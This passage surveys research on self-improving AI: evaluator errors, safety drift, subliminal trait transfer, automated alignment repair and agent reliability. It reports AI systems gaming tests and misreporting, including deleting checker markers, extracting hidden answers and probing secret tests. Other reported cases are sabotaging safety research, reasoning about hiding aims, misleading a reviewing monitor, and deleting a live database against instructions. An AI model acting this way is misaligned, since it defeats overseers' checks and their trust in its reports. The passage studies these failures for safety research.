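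Ranked by score alone, the second variant would have come first. The researchers noticed the problem because they could see the deletion in the system's record of changes. The checking functions were hidden from the agent, and Zhang and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding them did not prevent gaming, because the checker relied on markers in code that the agent could edit, and an evaluator is independent of a system only if the system cannot alter the evaluator's inputs.

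The experiment was small, and its fault was easy to spot because a reviewer who knew about the markers needed to read only a few lines. Sakana AI acknowledges that preventing such attempts needs more work.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A faulty score can also affect behaviour that it was never meant to measure. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They further trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks used in producing Claude, choosing tasks they knew were open to such cheating. One cheat made the test program stop early in a way that counted as a pass.

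The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it began to do worse on tests for other misbehaviour that nobody had trained it to show. It cooperated with imagined malicious actors and reasoned about hiding its aims from its developers. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect.

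Standard safety training on chat conversations helped only in part. The model behaved well in conversations of that kind but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted as an agent. Three remedies worked better:

- preventing the model from cheating during training;
- using more varied examples in safety training;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a method called inoculation prompting.

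With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated on nearly all the tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. According to the researchers, a model that cheats against its instructions also strengthens whatever it has learned to associate with cheating, including other kinds of wrongdoing, and permission to cheat weakens that association. The method reduces the harm outside the tests but does not correct the score.

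The study suggests that during self-improvement, a bug in a coding test can cause problems beyond worse code. It does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training, because the team supplied knowledge of the cheats and picked vulnerable tasks.

### Where a program can check the answer

These problems all depend on the size and kind of the evaluator's errors, and in some fields the evaluator makes almost none. A proof checker for formal mathematics accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a loop can try a million proofs without getting an invalid one accepted, as long as the checker has no bugs. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

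Code that has to run fast is almost as easy to score. In Anthropic's test with training code, a timer measures speed with little room for dispute, but the correctness checks have to catch code that is fast because it skips part of the work. A test suite can also measure one property well and omit another that matters, such as how much memory a program uses.

Gains on a faulty test can still reflect real improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, about twice the first agent's share, although that run had not used Polyglot to select agents. The best agent from the Polyglot run made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. Neither gain could come from exploiting quirks of the benchmark that guided the search.

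### How well a model can judge its own answers

Many tasks have no proof checker or timer, and a model that improves on them without outside help has to judge its own answers. This can work if judging is easier than answering, as it is for a person who cannot solve a crossword clue but recognises the solution. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. For tasks with right and wrong answers, it is

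gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right. It then marks them and keeps 32 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. About 52 per cent of the kept answers are right, compared with 40 per cent of the full set. The gap is 12 percentage points, so training on the kept answers should help. If the model instead keeps half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, accuracy stays at 40 per cent and the gap is zero. Its marks then contain no information that could improve it, even if it is very confident in them.

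The gap varied greatly between tasks. On trivia questions it was close to zero for models of every size, including one that answered 41 per cent correctly. A model that has not learned a fact cannot use it to check an answer. The largest models benefited on small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. One solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and about 26 per cent of the answers it selected were right. Smaller models gained nothing, so a particular model may be unable to check a solution even when checking is easy in theory.

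The gains also ran out quickly. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of every size they tried. The answers became less varied too. If a model rejects a rare correct answer, training makes that answer rarer, so later rounds are less likely to find it. Part of the apparent improvement in the first round came from the smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format.

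Self-judgement also breaks the opening arithmetic's assumption that error is independent of quality, because a model may miss the same mistakes when marking an answer that it missed when writing it. When the models in this study marked their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common mark was 10. Combining several ways of marking helped somewhat, since different methods made different mistakes.

The gap widened as the separate judging model became more capable. It narrowed as the answering model became more capable, because a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. A judge that stays the same while successors improve will therefore help less and less.

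These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes at which self-improvement began to work are a poor guide to current systems. The finding that self-improvement depends on judgement has held up better. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the gap as what drives improvement, and predicts that progress slows as the gap narrows, possibly before it closes. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap is not universal, and that models correcting themselves without outside feedback sometimes make their answers worse.

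*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that small models often changed correct answers into wrong ones, while models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with known answers. Others have reported self-improvement in much smaller models, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the model type. A model with 4 billion parameters improved on its own at logic puzzles about two or three people, some of whom always lie, but it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight people unless someone supplied the answers.

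## How faults pass from one version to the next

When one version of a self-improving system writes the notes, code or training data for the next, it may pass on its faults along with its skills, and the change itself may introduce new faults. If this continues, the system drifts, meaning that its behaviour changes gradually over successive versions in a way that nobody chose.

### A simple model of drift

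Suppose a system makes a certain kind of error in a share *f* of its tasks. After each change, the share becomes

next f = a × f + b.

The number *a* is the factor by which existing faults are multiplied in the next version. If *a* is 0.8, four-fifths of them remain, and if it is 1.2, they become a fifth more common. The number *b* is the amount each change adds to the error rate. The table starts from an error rate of 0.5 per cent and sets *b* at 0.5 percentage points. Its figures illustrate the model and were not measured in any real system.

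| Changes so far | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| 12 | 2.4% | 6.5% | 24.2% |

When *a* is 0.8, the rate settles at b/(1 − a) = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 per cent, five times the original rate, because by then each change removes as many old faults as it adds new ones. When *a* is 1.2, the rate passes 10 per cent at the eighth new version and keeps climbing.

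Early tests would hardly distinguish these cases. After one change the error rates are 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, so a tester who ran 1,000 tasks would expect about 9 errors in one case and 11 in the other. Chance could easily produce that difference.

Screening each change before accepting it lowers *b*, while repairing inherited faults lowers *a*. Halving *b* works well if *a* is 0.8, since the rate then settles at 1.25 per cent. If *a* is 1.2, halving *b* only delays the 10 per cent mark from the eighth version to the eleventh. The model shows what evidence to look for, although real faults will not follow a formula with two fixed numbers. It is much easier to find that self-improvement adds faults than that it multiplies them.

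### Safety before and after self-improvement

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the broadest evidence that self-improvement adds faults in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested AI agents for safety before and after the agents improved themselves, and looked at changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which one or more agents carry out the steps of a task). They coined the word "misevolution" for unintended changes that lead to harm.

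| What changed | System | Who chose the change | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, on four models with 7 or 14 billion parameters | The model wrote its own practice tasks, and a fixed program retrained it | Safe responses to harmful requests fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | The agent set new tasks based on its failures, and a fixed program retrained it | Unsafe actions completed rose from 39.5% to 55.3% |
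| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent | The agent wrote strategies based on its past attempts | Refusals to write malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents built on eight different models | The agent wrote tools and reused them | 65.5% of cases were unsafe, with no earlier figure to compare |
| Workflow | AFlow, a search program | The program varied the workflow, and the researchers took the version with the best coding score | Refusals to write malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

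Only the agents that wrote strategies or tools chose the content of their own changes. Absolute Zero and SEAgent chose what to practise, but people had fixed how the practice would alter the weights. In AgentGen, developers retrained a Llama model on planning tasks that language models had generated, and the model's safety score also fell.

The systems did become more capable. SE-Agent, for example, solved 60 per cent of a sample of 50 programming tasks, up from 46 per cent, and AFlow raised accuracy on a coding test from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent. Anyone who looked only at these scores would have accepted the changes.

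Some of the decline in safety is a side effect of greater skill. In one test, SEAgent had to ask a chatbot a question on a phishing page, a fake website set up to trap visitors. The original agent only managed to click on the text box, so it never reached the dangerous button. The improved agent could complete the task and clicked the button. Its risk awareness had not improved along with its skill, but a test that counts completed unsafe actions will also rate an agent as safe when it lacks the skill to complete them. Greater skill does not explain every case. The original agent refused a request to insert a horrifying picture into a video to frighten viewers, while the improved agent started working on it.

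The AFlow result also has a fairly innocent explanation. The new workflow made three attempts at each task and then chose one of the answers. A reviewer who read it would have seen only a sensible way to improve accuracy. But Shao and colleagues found that the choosing step favoured detailed answers, so it would pick working malicious code over a harmless simulation. If each attempt independently refused 36.3 per cent of the time, and the choosing step always took an answer over a refusal, 4.8 per cent of requests would end in refusal. This is close to the 5.6 per cent the researchers found, though the attempts were probably not independent.

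The results for tools are harder to interpret. Each agent received a harmless task for which it might write a tool, then a similar task in which reusing the tool could be dangerous. One agent wrote a function that accepted any web address ending in an approved name, which later let through a malicious site with a similar name. GPT-4o did worst, with 76 per cent of cases unsafe. But Shao and colleagues did not measure how often the same models write insecure code without an old tool to reuse, so these rates do not establish that reusing tools made the models less safe.

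### Gradual and sudden decline

Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's self-training on two models for 200 steps and tested their safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards throughout, so they describe the damage as cumulative. In the drift model, this is evidence that *b* is above zero, but not that *a* is above 1, because faults that merely add up would also produce a steady decline. Apart from one memory experiment, the other systems were tested only before and after self-improvement.

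In that experiment, a customer service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored what happened. Its safety stayed stable until round 60 and then collapsed, so a tester who checked the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund a few rounds before the collapse and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

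The researchers also wrote memories by hand to test how seven leading models would respond. Each of the 40 cases contained a record of a bad habit earning good ratings. In one run, an AI judge marked 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 responses as unsafe, and 14 of GPT-5's. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe response. When a user reported a gunshot wound, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested deep breathing, while Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the record, reasoning that an emergency mattered more than satisfaction scores. These cases show how strongly a misleading memory can affect a model, but not how often an agent would create one for itself.

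### What causes the decline

Absolute Zero's practice material consisted of ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers found nothing harmful in it. They then retrained the original model on the correct solutions from the self-training run, using a standard process run by people, and this reduced safety more than self-training had. The original model responded safely to 70.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 63.5 per cent for the self-trained model and 52.25 per cent for the one retrained in the standard way.

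A model can therefore lose its safety training even when it does not direct its own improvement. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is often shallow, so later training for another skill overwrites it, much as SEAL forgot older passages when it learned new ones. Self-improvement makes this harder to prevent. A developer who retrains a model can add safety examples to the data, but when a system writes its own data, there may be nobody who can add them.

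The remedies that Shao and colleagues tried all helped, but none restored the original level of safety:

- After extra safety training on 1,000 examples, one Absolute Zero model rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent safe responses, compared with 64 per cent before self-training.
- When an instruction told SE-Agent to treat its memories only as references, refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. The agent solved as many programming tasks as before.
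- A safety instruction in AFlow's choosing step raised refusals from 5.6 to 13.1 per cent, compared with 36.3 originally.

A safety instruction had a larger effect when agents took in tools from the internet. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked models to turn them into tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 2.7 per cent of the time, but 68.5 per cent of the time when the prompt asked it to assess safety first. For tools that agents write themselves, the team proposes an automatic scan before a tool enters the collection and another check at each reuse, but it did not test these measures.

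All these remedies except the scan treat a fault that people have already found. To add the safety instruction to AFlow, the researchers first had to find which step caused the trouble, and nobody could have known before the search that such a step would exist.

### Training on a predecessor's output

A system can also pass on faults through the data it generates for its successor. The best-known early concern was model collapse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a language model on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and the output eventually became nonsense.

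A simple calculation shows how the range narrows. If you fit a normal distribution to 100 numbers, draw 100 new numbers from it, fit another distribution to those, and continue, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent in each round. This happens because a sample is on average slightly less spread out around its own mean than the distribution it came from. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is about 37 per cent of the original.

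Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse depends on discarding the original data. When they kept that data and added each generation's output to it, the errors stopped growing. Developers have little reason to discard it, so model collapse is now mainly of historical interest. Keeping old data preserves what a successor might otherwise lose, but it does not remove unwanted traits that the new data may carry.

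### Traits hidden in numbers

Data can carry such traits even when it appears to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
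3. A program discards every response that contains anything other than numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student, a copy of the same base model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

Anyone inspecting the training data would find only numbers. More serious traits than a favourite animal can also pass on this way. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment passed from a teacher to a student through benign answers that another model had filtered. The effect was strongest when the model that wrote the answers belonged to the same family as the teacher.

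Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights toward the teacher's, which can also pass on traits that the outputs do not mention. They found no transfer through numbers between models that started from different weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that shared starting weights are necessary, because without them the student does not link patterns in the numbers to the same preference as the teacher does.

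Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this condition on small models and found that it affects the strength of the transfer but is not strictly necessary. They counted a student as having acquired a preference for an animal if it showed that preference more strongly than every comparison student trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students met this standard, and the typical student among them was 35 percentage points more likely to name the animal. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19 per cent met it, and the typical increase among them was 0.8 percentage points. Even when the models had different designs, 14 per cent of students met the standard.

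Self-improving systems usually meet the condition for strong transfer because a version that trains on its own output starts as a copy of its teacher. A company that trains a new base model from scratch on data generated by the old one can expect much weaker transfer, though perhaps still some.

### How fragile the effect is

The strength of subliminal learning also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In the paper's experiments, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student named the wolf in 50 per cent of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training,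 but in 13 per cent when the researchers removed them, close to the 9 per cent for a model without this training.

Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA. They agree that training all the weights on a modest amount of data transfers very little. A student trained this way on 25,800 sequences named the cat 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a student with the smallest possible set of additional weights. But they found that any restraint on the training, including a penalty for moving far from the original weights, had an effect similar to LoRA's. Using many more examples also strengthened the transfer. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small model after training all its weights, which LoRA cannot explain.

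In these experiments, hidden traits pass most easily through updates stored in a small set of additional weights, which is the kind SEAL uses. Developers therefore can't assume that restraining an update also limits its side effects. Testing can miss these traits too. Feng and colleagues found that many students named the wrong animal, or none, when asked for a favourite, but still mentioned the right one in stories and everyday replies. They recommend testing with both direct questions and open-ended prompts.

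Most of these experiments cover a single step from teacher to student, so they give little evidence of whether a trait grows over several versions. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) followed a trait for two rounds. A judge with a hidden preference for an animal chose between pairs of answers, and a student learned from its choices. In some cases, the student's preference grew from the first round to the second. An *a* above 1 would produce this pattern, but so would an *a* of 1 with new bias added in each round. The effect was also weak and inconsistent between animals.

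### Two futures

In June 2026 Anthropic described two ways misalignment might develop if AI systems built their own successors. The rare cases of misalignment in present models could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. Or the models could be aligned well enough, and good enough at research, to find fixes that people have not. They might also be wise enough to stop development if they found none. Anthropic is unsure which is more likely, and says people may be unable to build the tools they would need to find out which course they are on. The drift model's two cases look almost the same at first, which is one reason to take this last worry seriously.

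At least one fault has become rarer under human direction. Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and the company believes that newer training environments are responsible. It also admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, so people partly fixed the problem without having seen its full extent.

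### Can AI systems find the repairs?

The best test of the hopeful future so far is an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It follows Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), whose agent *A3* reduced several safety failures, including sycophancy and political bias, with little human help. Chen and colleagues covered ten failures:

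- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief;
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak;
- following instructions hidden in data;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- hallucination;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the remaining gap that the method closed:

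closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score).

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 per cent on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, instead of the ordinary average of 0.5. If it makes no progress on one of them, it scores zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

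According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. This is good evidence that most of the improvement was real. The results did not generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, so it mattered that the score covered more than one.

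### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten failures, the team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The contest was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test it and try again, while the AI made about 150 scored attempts. The AI result is the best of those attempts, so it is biased upwards. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas.

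Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception, while the proposals of six human researchers closed 20 per cent on average. The agents' advantage is much smaller when the best methods are compared. Anthropic states that the best AI method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human one. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas after seeing results, as the agents could.

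In the study, agents that began from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction, with 30 runs of each kind. An AI agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. People still chose the failures and the benchmarks, which Chen and colleagues consider a sensible division of labour.

### Cheating and the repair of a stronger model

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result. These figures count only the cheating caught by the monitor, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents. Anthropic is cautiously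 optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

In the part of the study closest to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Repairing one failure can make another worse, so Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten failures together. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

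The result is promising, but the scores are not quite comparable. Sonnet 5 searched for data that would raise its score on this particular audit, while Anthropic's own training had to address much more than these ten failures. The model that Sonnet 5 repaired was also only slightly more capable, scoring 158 on a general capability index compared with Sonnet 5's 156. Whether a model can repair a far more capable successor remains open.

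### Faults that nobody measures

The study deals with faults common enough to have benchmarks, while Anthropic's compounding scenario begins with rare ones. A fault that appears in 0.5 per cent of conversations, the starting rate in the drift model, has about a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in an audit of 100 conversations. If the audit missed it, the agents would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using the record of earlier versions to train a model to predict which rare failures a new version is likely to have.

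They also did not check whether the repairs survive further training. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a model became less safe after practising harmless coding tasks, so a repaired version might lose its repairs when it next improves itself. Each round would then need new repairs, which might come too slowly. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the benchmarks gave quick results. But some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and finding them could require many long runs. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

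## Whether more capable systems are less predictable

Developers can repair only the faults they know about. According to one long-standing argument, people will know less about how AI systems behave as the systems become more capable. If that is right, successful self-improvement makes a system less predictable, even if its evaluator is accurate and it inherits no faults.

### Predicting moves and predicting results

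The argument that more capable systems are less predictable began as a problem in fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence but never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, quotes Vinge's conclusion that once there are intelligences greater than our own, extrapolation breaks down and the world passes "beyond our understanding".

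Yudkowsky developed the idea with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers could have predicted every move, they could have played as well by making those moves themselves. They could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move, but they knew it would try to win. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, people can predict the consequences of such a machine's moves better than the moves themselves.

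Yampolskiy, who had surveyed self-improving software in 2015, argued in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a smarter system, even if they know its goals, because anyone who could would be just as smart. This still leaves room for predicting many of the system's actions, though not all of them. A weak chess player, for example, can often tell that a grandmaster is about to recapture a queen. People can also predict what a system will do by running a copy of it, which doesn't require them to be as smart as the system. Testing a model before release works this way, and it predicts the model's behavior as long as the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

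Results become easier to predict as the difference in skill grows. Under the Elo rating system, a chess player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to take this share of the points:

expected share = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the Elo rating system, two equally rated players each have an expected score of 50 per cent. The stronger player's expected score rises to 91 per cent with a 400-point lead and 99 per cent with an 800-point lead. A player who is 800 points behind has little idea what move the opponent will make next but can be confident of losing.

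Reliability mostly depends on whether people can predict a system's results. A firm that uses AI to enter invoices needs to know whether the entries will be right, but the order in which the system reads the pages hardly matters. Chess is an unusually easy case for predicting only the result, because every legal move is harmless and winning is exactly what the programmers wanted. An agent working on a company's computers, however, can do damage on the way to its goal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

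An observer can also be wrong about the goal. Someone who assumed that the Darwin Gödel Machine would stop inventing tool results would not have expected it to delete the markers that exposed the invented ones. A more skilled system is more likely to achieve its goal, but this helps people predict the result only if they know the goal. A system that builds a smarter successor has the same difficulty predicting what the successor will do.

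### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the most widely quoted measure of what AI agents can do, expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then has an agent try each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success.

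The two values can be far apart. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR put the 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more, the point beyond which it considers its measurements unreliable. The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80 per cent horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours. A curve of the kind METR uses has the form

odds of success = (h/t)^k,

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, *t* is the length of the task and *k* sets how steeply success falls. If the horizon is exactly 16 hours, Naam's figure implies that *k* is 1, which gives these values:

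| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 64 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour 47 minutes | 90% |
| 10 minutes | 99% |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in fifty were impossible because of a bug, even a perfect agent would score only 98 per cent.

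A model with a longer horizon fails less often on any given task. If the horizon in this example doubled and the curve kept its shape, success on four-hour tasks would rise from 80 to 89 per cent. METR finds that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have followed very similar trends, so more capable models have become more reliable in this sense. But users may not notice if they respond by assigning longer tasks. Someone who always assigns work at the 50 per cent horizon will see half of it fail, however capable the model is, and each failure will waste more work as the tasks get longer.

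The curve also gives little information about individual tasks. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A single trial run would correctly predict the next result for most of these tasks, whereas someone who knew only the average would expect even odds on each.

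### One model with three horizons

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model's measured time horizon depended mainly on how METR counted cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests.

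| How METR counted cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

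The table describes the same model each time, so the differences reflect uncertainty in the measurement, not erratic behaviour. But that uncertainty came from the model's conduct, because a model that solved or failed tasks honestly would have had only one horizon.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in observed cheating would therefore be hard to interpret.

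### Whether reliability rises with accuracy

Rabanser's team, which shares several members with Kirgis's team, tested whether more accurate agents are also more reliable. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent did 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

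| Dimension | What the team measured | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, new formats and reworded instructions | Most models already handle faults and formats well; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and separates successes from failures | Better match with the success rate; mixed results on separating the two |
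| Safety | How often agents break rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the breaches are | Far fewer breaches |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The team reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over the 24 months covered, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

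Consistency needs careful interpretation. If an agent solves a task in a share *p* of its runs, the consistency of its outcome on that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents with 60 per cent accuracy can therefore have very different scores. One that solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time scores 1, while one that solves each task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. The first agent's failures are easier to work around, like those of the invoice system that failed only on foreign currency.

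But the formula also penalises a model for starting to solve tasks it could not solve before. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and attributed this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem. Some of the difference may be because small models fail the same tasks every time, which is predictable but undesirable.

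### Knowing which tasks will fail

The predictability results are the most directly relevant to whether people can rely on an agent. Suppose an agent enters 100 invoices and gets 90 right. If it reports 90 per cent confidence in every entry, it is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, but a clerk can't tell which ten entries to correct. Now suppose it reports 99 per cent confidence in 85 entries, of which 84 are right, and 40 per cent in the other 15, of which 6 are right. The clerk can check those 15 and catch nine of the ten errors. How well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures is called discrimination.

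Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its actual success rate, has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates a model's successes from its failures, has not improved noticeably on GAIA and has become worse in some of the newest models. It has improved on τ-bench, though from a very low level. For most models on that benchmark, setting aside the answers with the lowest confidence worked no better than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

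The team's combined predictability score can hide this difference. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence scores 0.79. If its accuracy and confidence both rise to 90 per cent, it scores 0.91, although it still cannot identify any of its failures in advance. A rising score may therefore reflect higher accuracy alone.

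The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, relied on an older model to judge safety, and had a small sample of 26 customer service tasks. Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability is just a matter of capability, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent and is right to be certain. They agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from it and that people keep giving them harder tasks.

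### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail in a consistent way or at random. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10 and the error is the squared distance from it. A model that answers 12 every time has an error of 4, all from bias. A model that alternates between 8 and 12 also has an error of 4, but its average is 10, so all of its error comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They measured it on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

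The clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every model and type of task the team examined. Harder questions usually take longer, which could explain this, so the team also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance still made up much more of their error.

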